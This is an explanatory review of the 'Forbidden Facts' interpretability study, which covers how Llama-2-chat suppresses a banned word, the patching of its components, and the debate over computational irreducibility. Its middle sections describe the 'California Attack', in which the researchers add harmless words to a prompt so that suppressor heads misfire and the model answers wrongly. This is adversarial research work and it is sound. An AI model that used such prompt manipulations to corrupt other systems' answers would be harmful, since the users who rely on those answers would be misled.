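# "Forbidden Facts" in Llama-2: an attempt to reverse-engineer how a language model avoids a banned word

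## What was Llama-2 asked to do, and why?

*Forbidden Facts* (2023), by Tony T. Wang, Miles Wang, Kaivalya Hariharan and Nir Shavit, is a study in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. It examines how Llama-2-chat, Meta's family of conversational language models, responds when the correct answer is a banned word. An instruction at the top of the prompt describes the model as an obedient assistant that answers truthfully and with a single word, and then bans the word "California". The user's message is the unfinished sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". If the banned word is instead an irrelevant one, such as "floor", the model completes the sentence correctly. When "California" is banned, the probability of the correct answer drops sharply, and the model often gives a wrong answer.

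Tony Wang, Hariharan and Shavit worked at MIT and Miles Wang at Harvard. They presented the project at the Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB) and Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) workshops of NeurIPS 2023, a large annual machine-learning conference. The paper went online on December 14, 2023. That month the team also published an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, about what they had learned. They had hoped to reverse-engineer the whole mechanism, but they got only as far as identifying about 35 internal parts that suppress the banned word and finding a way to make some of them misfire.

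### Why study a banned word?

The team's larger concern was that developers train a chatbot towards several aims at once, and these aims can conflict. The team's poster gives the example of a user who asks for misinformation, where being helpful means complying but being harmless means not spreading falsehoods. Developers would like to decide in advance which aim takes priority, but nobody knows how to do that robustly. Prompts known as jailbreaks can still get a model to do what its training should have ruled out.

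Meta ran into this conflict while building the Llama-2 models. During training, a second network called a reward model scores the chatbot's candidate answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. Touvron and colleagues (2023) noted in *Llama 2* that helpfulness and safety "sometimes trade off", which makes it hard for a single reward model to judge both, so they trained one for each. Using two reward models shapes the finished chatbot, but it does not explain how the chatbot's computations settle a conflict.

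The forbidden-fact task measures the conflict between truthfulness and obedience through the probability of one word, "California", which truthfulness favours and obedience counts against. The prompt also demands a one-word answer, so the model can't comply by describing the state without naming it. But the task is artificial. Few users ask a question and ban its answer, and the mechanism for avoiding a word may not resemble the one that makes a model refuse a dangerous request.

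There was little earlier research on such conflicts. Miles Wang observed in a class write-up of the same project that studies of circuits (the sets of internal parts and connections that together produce one behaviour) had usually used prompts with one distinct task. Others were starting to study related cases. At the same SoLaR workshop, Campbell and colleagues (2023) reported in *Localizing Lying in Llama* that they had instructed a Llama model to lie and could make it honest again by intervening on 46 attention heads.

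Earlier research had already examined how models recall facts, which is one half of the forbidden-fact conflict. Kevin Meng and colleagues had traced factual recall in GPT-style models largely to middle layers, at the point where the model processes the last token of the subject (here, the bridge). Mor Geva and colleagues had divided the process into three steps. Early layers add many of the subject's attributes to its representation, information about the relation ("is in the state of") moves to the end of the prompt, and attention heads there extract the matching attribute. The team therefore focused on the other half, how the model obeys the ban by lowering the probability of a word it would otherwise produce.

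The team began with Llama-2-7b-chat, the smallest version, with about seven billion parameters. Miles Wang says they chose it because it performed the task reliably, had public weights, and was cheap to run. They had earlier tried GPT-2-XL, an older model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions, but the results were not reliable.

### How a transformer arrives at the next word

Llama-2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token's position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda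 and colleagues, 2021) sets out this way of describing transformers and treats the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information through it.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a bank of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. To say that a head "attends to" a token means that it gives that token a large weight. The head then writes the following vector into the current position's stream:

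output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV

Here xⱼ is the content of the stream at position j, aᵢⱼ is the weight on that position, and W_OV is a matrix fixed by training. Elhage and colleagues stress that one set of weights in the head determines where it attends, and a separate set, the OV circuit, determines what it writes once it attends there. A head could thus suppress "California" by attending to that word in the instruction and writing a vector that lowers the word's score, and it could fail at either step independently.

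The second part of each layer, the MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the first matrix as a collection of pattern detectors and the second as the vectors that each detected pattern adds to the stream.

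After the last layer, only the stream at the final position counts towards the next token. In the forbidden-fact prompts, that position falls at the end of the marker that closes the user's turn, just where the one-word answer has to begin. The model rescales the summed vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, W_U, to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Wang and colleagues put the whole calculation in one line:

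next-token distribution = Softmax( W_U · LayerNorm( Σᵢ rᵢ ) )

Each component rᵢ is the initial embedding, the output of one attention head or the output of one MLP, always at the last position. The 7b model has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP, so it has 1,057 components: 1,024 heads, 32 MLPs and the embedding.

The investigation relies on this sum because whatever steers the model away from "California" must reach the output through one or more of the 1,057 terms, however long the chain of events in earlier layers. The rescaling step complicates the analysis slightly. Llama 2's version, RMSNorm, divides the summed vector by its root mean square, so a change in one component also alters the scale of all the others.

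### The prompts and the filters

The team adapted 2,634 prompts from CounterFact, a set of factual statements that Meng and colleagues built to test methods of editing what a model has memorised. Each fact comes with three words to forbid: the correct answer, a related wrong answer and an unrelated word. For the bridge, these might be "California", the name of another state, and "floor". Prompts that forbid the correct answer are called competing, because truthfulness and obedience then conflict, and the rest are called non-competing.

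The non-competing prompts are the control. They have the same instructions and question as the competing prompts and differ only in which word they ban, so any difference in Llama-2's behavior comes from that word. A comparison with prompts that had no ban would also have included any effect of the extra sentence itself.

Two filters then narrowed the data:

- The model had to give the correct answer a probability above 50% when the prompt forbade a different word.
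- Forbidding the correct answer had to cut the odds of that answer at least 100-fold. (The odds are the ratio p/(1−p), so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1.)

The first filter removes facts that the model does not know, which is hard to object to. The second removes prompts on which the ban had little effect. This is reasonable for a team looking for a mechanism, since they cannot study it where it does not operate. It also means that every remaining prompt shows strong suppression because it was selected for that.

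Even when the banned word is strongly suppressed, the model can still be likely to say it. If the model gives "California" a probability of 99.9% on the non-competing prompt, the odds are 999 to 1. Cutting those odds 100-fold leaves about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. That prompt passes the filter, but the model would still output the banned word about nine times in ten.

Wang and colleagues report that forbidding the correct answer lowers its log-odds by an average of 3.055 dits in the 7b model. A dit is a tenfold change in odds, so the average fall is about 1,100-fold. Averaging the logarithms keeps a few extreme prompts from dominating the result, as they would if the ratios themselves were averaged.

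This figure appears to come from prompts that had already passed the filters. Miles Wang says the filtering removed the outer regions of the team's plot of competing against non-competing probabilities. The average on such data could not have been below 2 dits, and it was about one dit above that minimum. The figure therefore shows the size of the effect only on prompts where it is large, not how often Llama-2 respects a ban. The paper also does not say whether the 2,634 prompts were counted before or after filtering, so the share of failures cannot be calculated from that number. This omission matters because *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that models often produce a banned word, and more often when the word was likely in the first place.

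The team's best guess was that the model replaces the right answer with its second-ranked answer to the factual question. They offered this explanation for a variant of the bridge prompt in which the model suppresses "California" by mistake. Their own copy of the 7b model output "San Francisco", which ranked second even though it is a city and the sentence calls for a state. A copy hosted by an outside company output "Bay". The team did not consider the theory perfect, because they could also get "San Francisco" from the hosted copy by changing which word the prompt banned. Still, the guess fits a mechanism that pushes one word down and leaves the rest of the ranking roughly unchanged, without requiring the model to look for a sensible substitute.

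### Why the team measured in log-odds

Most interpretability work at the time measured the effect of an intervention as a difference in probability or log probability. Wang and colleagues argued for log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), because the other two measures miss large changes near the ends of the scale. In their example, a token's probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. This is an increase of less than one percentage point, but the odds rise from 99:1 to nearly 1,000,000:1, a change of about 4 dits. A change of that size requires a large shift in the model's logits, and therefore in its internal activations.

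The same arithmetic shows where each of the usual measures goes blind:

| Change in probability | Difference in probability | Change in log-probability (base 10) | Change in log-odds (dits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 99.9999% | +1.0 point | +0.004 | +4.0 |
| 50% to 90% | +40 points | +0.26 | +0.95 |
| 1% to 0.0001% | −1.0 point | −4.0 | −4.0 |

Differences in probability shrink near both 0% and 100%. Log-probability clearly reflects a fall from 1% but barely reflects a rise from 99%. This insensitivity near 100% would be a serious problem for the forbidden-fact task, because the model often starts out giving the right answer a probability close to 100%, and a component that lowered it from 99.9999% to 99% would seem to have almost no effect.

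The paper supports the choice with a theorem that adding a constant c to a token's logit, with the other logits unchanged, shifts that token's log-odds by exactly c nats (the unit for natural logarithms). To see why, write z for the token's logit and S for the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. The softmax gives the token a probability of eᶻ/(eᶻ + S) and all other tokens combined a probability of S/(eᶻ + S). The odds are the ratio of the two, eᶻ/S, and their natural logarithm is z − log S. Adding c to z therefore adds c to the log-odds, whatever the starting probability was. This means that log-odds measure an effect on the same scale as the network's logits. One dit is about 2.3 nats, so the average fall of 3.055 dits is equivalent to subtracting about 7 from the correct answer's logit and leaving the others unchanged.

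A real component writes a vector that changes many logits at once, and raising them all equally would change no probabilities. Log-odds measure the net effect on the answer token, which is what matters here, but they do not distinguish lowering the logit for "California" from raising the logits of other tokens.

"Forbidden Facts" also has a statistical reason for using log-odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a change in log-odds is a log Bayes factor, and the log Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence add up. On this reading, each component of Llama-2 supplies some evidence for or against "California", and the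 team could sum the components' separate effects to see how many it takes to reproduce the whole effect. The sum is exact only if the pieces of evidence are independent, which isn't guaranteed in a transformer because later components take the output of earlier ones as input.

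## Which parts of the model suppress the forbidden word?

The team used first-order patching to find which of the 1,057 components of Llama-2-7b-chat lower the odds of "California". This method replaces one component's output with its output from another prompt and measures only the direct effect on the answer.

### Patching one component at a time

The method needs a competing and a non-competing prompt about the same fact. The team ran the model on both and recorded every component's output at the last position. They then took the outputs from the non-competing run, replaced one of them with the same component's output from the competing run, added everything up again and recalculated the probability of "California". In Miles Wang's class write-up of *Forbidden Facts*, the score of component i is the average of this quantity:

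LO( rᵢ(competing) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(non-competing) ) − LO( Σⱼ rⱼ(non-competing) )

LO is the log-odds of the correct answer after the sum in brackets has gone through the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix. A negative score means the component suppresses the answer. Suppose the model gives "California" a probability of 99.9% on the non-competing prompt, and swapping in one head's output lowers this to 99.8%. The odds fall from 999:1 to 499:1, so the head scores −0.3 dits on that prompt. Ten such heads would cut the odds a thousandfold if their effects on the log-odds added up, even though this one lowers the probability by only 0.1 percentage points.

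The team ranked all 1,057 components by this score and patched them cumulatively, first the strongest suppressor, then the strongest two, and so on. Patching every component gives the same sum as the competing run and lowers the log-odds by the full 3.055 dits on average. Patching just the top 35, made up of 28 attention heads and seven MLPs, was enough to match that drop.

Miles Wang reports that the top 15 or so components produce about 80% of the effect, a figure given with an earlier count of 41 components. 80% of the final average is about 2.4 dits, or a 280-fold reduction in the odds. The other 20 components on the final list would then reduce the odds only a further fourfold.

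This experiment shows that the 35 outputs are sufficient, because putting them into a run that would otherwise answer "California" makes the suppression appear. It does not show that they are necessary, which would require putting non-competing outputs into a competing run and checking whether the suppression goes away. The class write-up mentions patching in both directions, but the score it defines covers only the first.

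### What the count of 35 leaves out

First-order patching attributes an effect to the component that writes it into the final sum, even if other parts of the model caused it. The team labelled heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L31H27 is in the last layer, where only that layer's MLP can still read its output. L18H9 has 13 layers after it, and its score ignores anything those layers do in response to its output.

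The ranking also omits everything that happens at earlier positions. By the end of the prompt, the model has somehow processed that the instruction banned "California" rather than merely mentioning it. The parts that do this may never write to the last position. The 35 components are therefore the final stage of the circuit, and a full account would have to trace their inputs.

The figure of 35 is also not strictly a minimum. The team ordered the components by their individual effects, which do not add up exactly, so another selection might reach the same total with fewer. The effects fail to add because of the last two steps of the calculation. Rescaling makes each component's weight depend on all the others, and the log-odds depend nonlinearly on the logits of all competing words, through a logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Later layers do not contribute, since first-order patching holds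 all the other outputs fixed. In an appendix to *Forbidden Facts*, the team tested how well the separate effects predict the joint one and found the components only partly independent. The final count at least does not assume that the scores add, because the team patched the components together.

Another limitation, which Miles Wang raises, is that it is unclear whether heads and MLPs are the right "basis" for the analysis. Engineers divide a transformer into these components, but its computation may not divide along the same lines. One MLP in the 7b model contains 11,008 hidden units, and the analysis counts it as a single component however many of those units matter.

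### Larger models need about as many components

The team repeated the analysis on the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat. Each model's number of components is its number of layers times the number of heads per layer, plus one MLP per layer and one embedding.

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | All components | Components needed | Share of all components | Average fall in log-odds |
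|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b | 32 × 32 | 1,057 | 35 | 3.3% | 3.05 dits |
| 13b | 40 × 40 | 1,641 | 36 | 2.2% | 4.26 dits |
| 70b | 80 × 64 | 5,201 | 34 | 0.7% | 3.78 dits |

The class write-up gives 10,570 components for the 70b model, which does not fit a model with 80 layers of 64 heads. The number is exactly ten times the 7b figure, which suggests that someone scaled it up with the parameter count.

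The number of suppressing components stayed almost flat as the model grew, although Miles Wang had expected it to increase. The effect became stronger, with a fall of 4.26 dits, or about 18,000-fold, compared with 1,100-fold in the 7b model. Wang attributes this to larger models having more circuits for more abilities, not simply bigger versions of the circuits in smaller models.

That may be right, but a constant count is weak evidence for it. An MLP in the 70b model has more than twice as many hidden units as one in the 7b model, so 34 components in the 70b model can do considerably more computation. The count also doesn't measure how hard each component is to explain, a shortcoming the team acknowledged.

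### The suppressor heads do not all work alike

One explanation could have covered all 28 heads if they had all done the same thing. The simplest candidate is that each head attends to the banned word and its OV circuit then lowers that word's score.

The averages fit this explanation. *Forbidden Facts* reports that the ten most important heads give the forbidden word 19.64% of their attention on average, compared with 0.86% for the other heads. It also measures how strongly heads suppress the word, with negative numbers meaning suppression. The top ten average −1.22 and the others 0.12. These differences show that the ranking picked out unusual heads.

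But an average of 19.64% means that the top ten heads direct about four-fifths of their attention elsewhere. Individual heads differ in where they attend and in what their OV circuits write. Miles Wang found that some attend more readily to certain categories of word, such as countries, or to certain individual words. The team also found that some heads lower the score of whatever they attend to, banned or not, so they suppress the right word only if something else directs their attention to it. The team exploited this weakness in the California Attack.

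Each kind of head therefore needs its own explanation. The two-step account describes what the leading heads do on average, but it cannot predict which words a given head attends to or how strongly that head suppresses them.

### Why do the heads attend to the banned word?

To explain how a suppressor head works, we need to explain how it attends to the forbidden word among all the words in the prompt. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to, then gives more weight to positions whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. It computes both from the residual stream, so they can reflect anything that earlier layers have added there.

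The key at "California" might mark the word as banned, and the query at the end of the prompt might match that mark. Or the query might carry the answer the model has just recalled and match any key that resembles it. In the second case, the head would attend to "California" because it is the right answer, and the ban would matter only because it puts the word in the prompt.

The team found that earlier layers enrich both keys and queries with information that raises attention to the forbidden word. To find out what this information was, they exchanged queries between competing and non-competing runs. Miles Wang reports that this did not change the attention the key received. Changing the information about the key's position in the prompt had no effect either. Wang concluded that the model must have some other, perhaps more complicated, way of directing attention to the forbidden word.

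The result of swapping the queries counts against the idea that they carry the identity of the banned word, since this is what differs between the runs. The queries could still carry the correct answer. If both runs ask about the Golden Gate Bridge, both queries may contain the recalled answer "California", and swapping them would leave that answer in place.

The final version of *Forbidden Facts* also shows that the heads respond differently from one another when query and key come from different runs. It measures the fit with R², where 1 would be a perfect fit. The value is 0.84 for L18H9, so its attention is largely the same after the exchange, but only 0.35 for L27H29. "No difference" is therefore a fair summary for only some heads.

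The team could not identify the rule that determines any head's attention. They set the seven MLPs aside before getting even partial results, because there was so little earlier work on reverse-engineering MLPs. They therefore could not fully explain the behaviour of any of the 35 components.

### Some components push the other way

Some components instead consistently raised the odds of the forbidden word when the prompt banned it. The team called these "Waluigi components" after the Waluigi effect, Cleo Nardo's conjecture that training a chatbot to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite.

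Some components promote the forbidden word, so the average fall of 3.055 dits is the net effect of suppression and promotion. The 35 strongest suppressors reach that figure before promotion is counted. If the effects roughly add, there must also be weaker suppressors whose effects the promoters cancel.

Whether these components are related to Nardo's conjecture is much less certain. A co-author of *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of GPT-2 by Callum McDougall and colleagues, suggested a more mundane explanation. Earlier researchers had found heads in GPT-2 that worked against the right answer on particular tasks, and had named them after those tasks. McDougall and colleagues concluded that the heads had a more general function. When earlier layers already favour a word that also occurs in the prompt, these heads make that word less likely, which keeps the model from being overconfident about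 repeating it.

By analogy, the promoting components in Llama-2 might only be correcting for too much suppression. The co-author's example was a component that raises a forbidden word's probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, a change of about 2 dits. That is a large effect by the team's measure, yet the model would still almost never say the word. This objection seems strong, because Nardo's conjecture is about what training makes easier to elicit, and opposing terms in a sum are not evidence of that without some comparison with a model that has not had the training.

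Copy suppression may also explain some of the 28 suppressor heads. A competing prompt meets both conditions for copy suppression, because factual recall favours "California" and the word appears in the prompt. A copy-suppressing head would therefore lower the odds of "California" even if the instruction mentioned the state without banning it. Comparing competing and non-competing prompts cannot separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the mention, because "California" does not appear in the non-competing prompts.

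### How the account changed

The published component counts changed over the course of the project. For the 7b model, the *Forbidden Facts* abstracts for the ATTRIB workshop and for SoLaR both give 41, while the later ATTRIB slides and the final paper give 35. The count also fell from 37 to 36 for the 13b model and from 38 to 34 for the 70b model. These changes don't affect the main finding that a few dozen components are enough to suppress the forbidden word.

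A more important correction concerns attention. The first version of the paper stated that the suppressor heads favoured correct answers to the factual question over all other words in the prompt, which would have partly explained how the heads find their target. After a reader cited the passage as evidence that the team understood the mechanism better than they claimed, the team replied that the passage was wrong and amended the paper. They had found the words that attract the heads by searching exhaustively through the model's embeddings, not by deriving them from a rule about correct answers. The class write-up still contains a version of the older claim, that the heads attend more to the forbidden word when it is the right answer.

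Late in the project, the team also discovered that their software had been running a faulty copy of Llama-2. They were using TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording a model's internal activations and replacing them during a run. At the time, the library converted models from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, into its own implementation, and the conversion for Llama-2 contained an error. The converted models still wrote coherent text, so their answers didn't reveal the error, but their logits differed significantly from those of the originals. The team reran the experiments with corrected code and got essentially the same results.

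The researchers admitted that they were lucky. This kind of investigation depends on small numerical differences between runs, so a fault in the conversion could have produced a convincing analysis of a model different from the one people use. They advised comparing a converted model with a known baseline before trusting any analysis of its internals.

The library has since changed its design to deal with this problem. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls the old approach of rewriting every architecture inside the library "a latent source of bugs". Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the Hugging Face implementation and adds a layer around it that lets researchers read and alter activations. Automatic tests compare the outputs with those of the original model.

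By default, the new version leaves the original weights alone, but some analyses need the older processing, which rearranges the weights to make the components easier to compare. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that logits will not match Hugging Face's with this processing on. Part of it subtracts an average from the unembedding matrix, which shifts all the logits for a given prompt by the same amount and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. A mismatch in raw logits therefore doesn't prove a fault in this mode, and it is safer to compare probabilities, or to compare logits before turning the processing on.

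## What does the California Attack show?

The team could not explain how any suppressor head finds the forbidden word, but they learned enough about some of the heads to deliberately make them misfire. In the California Attack, they added two harmless words to a prompt, and Llama-2 then failed to give a correct answer even though the prompt did not forbid it. They took this failure as evidence that word suppression may have no simple explanation.

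### How the attack works

Some suppressor heads lower the score of whatever they attend to, so a word that attracts them more strongly than the forbidden one is suppressed instead. The team searched for such words and found that "California" attracts L27H29. A similar search finds what a head writes once it attends to a word. According to Miles Wang's class write-up of *Forbidden Facts*, applying a head's OV matrix to the whole vocabulary and sorting the results gives the words that the head lowers most and least.

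The attack starts from a prompt that asks about the Golden Gate Bridge and forbids "floor". The choice of forbidden word matters because a head's attention weights add up to one. If L27H29 attended strongly to the forbidden word, less attention would be left for "California", so Wang advises banning a word to which the head tends to give little attention. The team then changed "an obedient assistant" in the opening instruction to "an obedient assistant from California". The added detail is irrelevant, but L27H29 attends to "California" and lowers its score, even though it is the correct answer.

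*Forbidden Facts* reports that the addition cut the probability of "California" from 96.3% to 17.7%. The odds went from 26 to 1 in favour to nearly 5 to 1 against, a 120-fold fall, or about −2.1 dits.

A real ban lowers the log-odds by 3.055 dits on average, which would have taken the same prompt from 96.3% to about 2%. The attack's effect is about two-thirds as large as that in dits, and about a ninth as large in odds. This is still a large effect for two words that forbid nothing, and it would have passed the team's 100-fold filter for strong suppression. The exact ratio means little, though, because it compares one hand-made prompt with an average over filtered prompts.

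### Repairing the damage

The team patched some of the model's components in the attacked run to find which were responsible. The probabilities below are the team's, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Run, with "floor" forbidden | Probability of "California" | Log-odds (dits) | Share of the fall undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 96.3% | +1.42 | – |
| "from California" added | 17.7% | −0.67 | 0% |
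| One head patched | 37.3% | −0.23 | 21% |
| Three heads patched | 59.9% | +0.17 | 40% |
| Three heads and four MLPs patched | 94.3% | +1.22 | 91% |

Seven of the 1,057 components account for nearly all of the damage. Measured in probability, the three heads seem to matter more than the four MLPs, since they restore 42 percentage points and the MLPs restore 34. Measured in log-odds, the MLPs seem to matter more, since the heads undo about 40% of the fall and the MLPs a further 50%. The split depends partly on the order of patching, and some of the MLPs may only be responding to the output of heads in earlier layers. Even so, the team's explanation of the attack is about heads, while about half of the repair came from MLPs, which they had set aside as too hard to study.

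Copy suppression, which is unrelated to bans, could also explain the attack, because "from California" adds to the prompt a word that the model already favours as its answer. If the same words had a similar effect in a prompt without a ban, the attack would show more about how Llama-2 handles repetition than about how it obeys instructions.

### How far does it reach?

The team built a few more attacks by hand. One works on the 13b model when the prompt forbids "table". For another, Miles Wang looked through the words that the suppressor heads lower most and wrote a prompt that described the model as an assistant "to Trump". When asked to name the 45th president of the United States, the model normally answered "Trump", but with this prompt its top answer was "Great".

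The results vary with the set-up, and the team called the attacks finicky. Their own copy of the 7b model output "San Francisco", while the hosted copy output "Bay". They suspected that slight differences in prompt construction explained this, but they could not make the outputs match.

"Forbidden Facts" does not report a success rate, so its results don't show how often adding "from" and the right answer breaks a prompt. The team could have measured this on their 2,634 factual prompts. A high rate would point to a general flaw in the mechanism, while a low rate would suggest that the published cases are rare accidents that the team found because they knew where to look.

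The team found no such attack for Llama-2-70b-chat, ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4. Wang took the 70b result as a sign that heuristics become more robust as models grow, but the evidence for this is thin. The team said they had made no concerted effort on the 70b model, which needs several high-end GPUs and had limited support in TransformerLens. They had counted its suppressing components but had not studied closely how these work, and they could not inspect OpenAI's models. The successful attacks came from studying particular heads, so a search without that information was mostly guesswork. One reader suggested compressing the 70b model to fit on a single GPU, looking for an attack on the compressed version and then confirming it on the full model.

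### Could the behaviour be computationally irreducible?

The team used these few cases to support a broad conjecture that word suppression may be computationally irreducible, meaning that one can predict it only by running the model. A faithful explanation matches what a model does, including its errors. The attack reveals an error that depends on which heads attend to which words, so a faithful explanation of word suppression has to account for such quirks. If there are many of them, a short explanation is unlikely to exist. The first takeaway on the poster for *Forbidden Facts* is that some behaviours "might be" irreducible.

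The idea comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram's work on cellular automata. A simple cellular automaton is a row of cells, each in one of a few colours. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new colour based on its own colour and those of its neighbours. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram compares three such rules. Two of them produce repetitive patterns, so anyone can work out a distant row without drawing the rows in between. If a pattern repeats every two steps, for instance, row 1,000,000 is the same as row 2. With the third rule, the only apparent way to find a distant row is to compute all the earlier ones. Knowing the rule completely doesn't help, because the difficulty lies in the amount of computation.

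The difference can be very large. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) considers how much work it takes to find one cell's value after t steps of a cellular automaton. For a repetitive rule, the work is roughly proportional to the number of digits in t, which is about log t. An automaton that can act as a general-purpose computer has to be simulated for about t steps, which takes exponentially longer. For a million steps, that means computing a million rows instead of handling a seven-digit number.

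Irreducibility in this sense concerns how fast anyone can compute an outcome, whereas the team's argument is about how long an explanation has to be. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) also defines the concept by speed: no method can compute an irreducible system's nth state faster than simulating it. Wolfram's automata have very short rules and behaviour that takes a long time to work out, whereas a telephone directory takes many pages to write down but very little time to consult. A long list of quirks could make Llama-2's behaviour more like the directory, tedious to describe but quick to predict. A definition based on speed also suits a process that can run for any number of steps, whereas the 7b model applies the same 32 layers for each word it produces.

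The team's concern makes more sense as a claim about length, and they moved towards that reading when they discussed proof. They wrote that proving a behaviour irreducible is roughly equivalent to computing its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. No algorithm can compute this length for every case. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and print it. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would also be below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

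A researcher who finds a short program therefore knows that the complexity is no greater than that program's length, but failing to find a shorter one does not prove that none exists. Wolfram's 1985 paper reaches a related result for scientific models. Once the models are powerful enough, no algorithm can always determine which is the simplest one that fits a given set of data. The team accepted that they could not prove their conjecture, but argued that some behaviours might still be irreducible and that researchers whose progress has stalled should be ready to switch to other problems or methods.

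They also quoted a talk, *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything* (Wolfram, 2023), in which Wolfram applied the idea to AI. He says that AIs using their full computational potential will be unpredictable, and that constraints making them predictable will limit what they can do. He presents this as a general principle and gives no evidence about any particular language model.

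Even if the conjecture is right, useful explanations are still possible. The team acknowledged that an irreducible system can have parts whose behaviour is easy to predict. In his 2024 essay *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning*, Wolfram is pessimistic about finding a "global human-level explanation" of a trained network, but he also holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility". He leaves open whether those pockets coincide with anything people want to know.

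Physicists have tested this on cellular automata. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into larger "supercells" and looked at the pattern only at intervals. This let them simplify automata from every class in Wolfram's classification, including the complex ones, and they found that a complex system can be predictable at a coarser level of description. The equivalent for Llama-2 might be an account that predicts roughly how much a prompt will suppress a word, but not always the exact output.

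### Arditi's objection

Andy Arditi, an interpretability researcher who has studied how Llama-2-7b-chat refuses harmful requests, drew the opposite conclusion from the attack. The team studied the heads, worked out how they could go wrong, and wrote a prompt that made the model fail as expected. The heads may follow a faulty heuristic, but the model uses it, and knowing about it helps to explain the model's behaviour. Arditi based part of this objection on the claim about correct answers that the team then withdrew. The objection still holds, because the team found the attack by examining the heads.

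One of the researchers replied that the answer depends on what "understanding" means. If it means predicting some non-trivial aspects of behaviour, Arditi was entirely right. The researcher's stricter standard was a description that always predicts the model's most likely next word and fits into a 100-page paper. The attack works only sometimes, and the researcher did not believe that 100 pages would be enough to describe when it works. The researcher added that, for AI safety, a faithful description should at least cover failures like this one, jailbreaks, and prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in text the model reads).

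The reply concedes a lot, because Arditi's weaker sense of understanding was enough for the team to discover a failure they had not seen before, which is much of what a safety researcher would want from an explanation. The stricter standard is also hard to apply. The researcher admitted that "faithful" is imprecise, and asked whether a 16-bit version of a network would count as a faithful description of the 32-bit version. The attack raises the same problem. The team's copy of Llama-2-7b-chat and the hosted copy answered the attack prompt differently, so if a faithful description must always give the same top word as the model, even a complete copy of the model could fail.

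### What a few examples can establish

The attack refutes the short explanation that Llama-2 lowers the probability of whichever word the prompt forbids. A slightly longer explanation is that certain heads lower the probability of whatever they attend to, and one of them attends to "California". This still accounts for the original example. Showing that no explanation under 100 pages is adequate would require evidence that exceptions keep accumulating, which a handful of hand-made prompts cannot provide.

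The attack can be finicky even if the model follows a simple rule. An attack counts as a success when some other word overtakes the right answer, which reduces a continuous difference in scores to a yes or no. If two words have nearly equal scores, a trivial change to the prompt can reverse their order. Some of the erratic results may come from this threshold, and tracking the log-odds of "California" across many variants of the prompt would show how much.

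The repair is harder to reconcile with the team's pessimism. If the failure came from many small effects throughout the network, patching seven components should not have undone 91% of it. Patching a few components does not always work this well. Arditi reports that a small set of heads in the same model is enough to cause a refusal, yet replacing their outputs with those from a harmless prompt did not stop the model from refusing a harmful one, apparently because other pathways also trigger refusal. The California Attack seems to have no comparable backup pathways.

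Finding a local cause does not fully explain the failure, because the team did not establish why L27H29 attends to "California" or what the four MLPs compute. They also reported the repair for only one prompt. Repeating it on many prompts would test their conjecture more directly. A fairly short account of the failures would probably be possible if the same few components were responsible each time, while the case for irreducibility would be stronger if each prompt needed a different set.

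## Is a simpler explanation possible, and is understanding the right goal?

*Forbidden Facts* gives two reasons why language models might not all be this hard to explain. Llama-2 may have messy mechanisms because it is not very capable, in which case more capable models could have simpler ones. Or attention heads and MLPs may be the wrong units for describing what the model does, and a simple explanation may exist in other terms.

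### Do stronger models have cleaner mechanisms?

A model that suppresses "California" because the prompt mentions the state in passing follows a poor rule. A more capable model might have learned a rule that is more reliable and easier to describe. The team's evidence is that they found no attack on the 70b model, though they had not examined it closely. The 13b model was no safer than the 7b one. Adding the same two words changed its top answer from "California" (93.9%) to "Sure thing!".

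A reliable mechanism need not be simple, since a model can also become more reliable by adding rules that cover more cases. Arithmetic seems to work this way in some models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found many neurons (the hidden units inside MLPs) that each respond to some pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raise the scores of numbers that fit it. The right answer gets the highest score because it fits many patterns. They found no general method of subtraction. The results were similar for Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, so the larger model also relied on many separate rules rather than a general algorithm.

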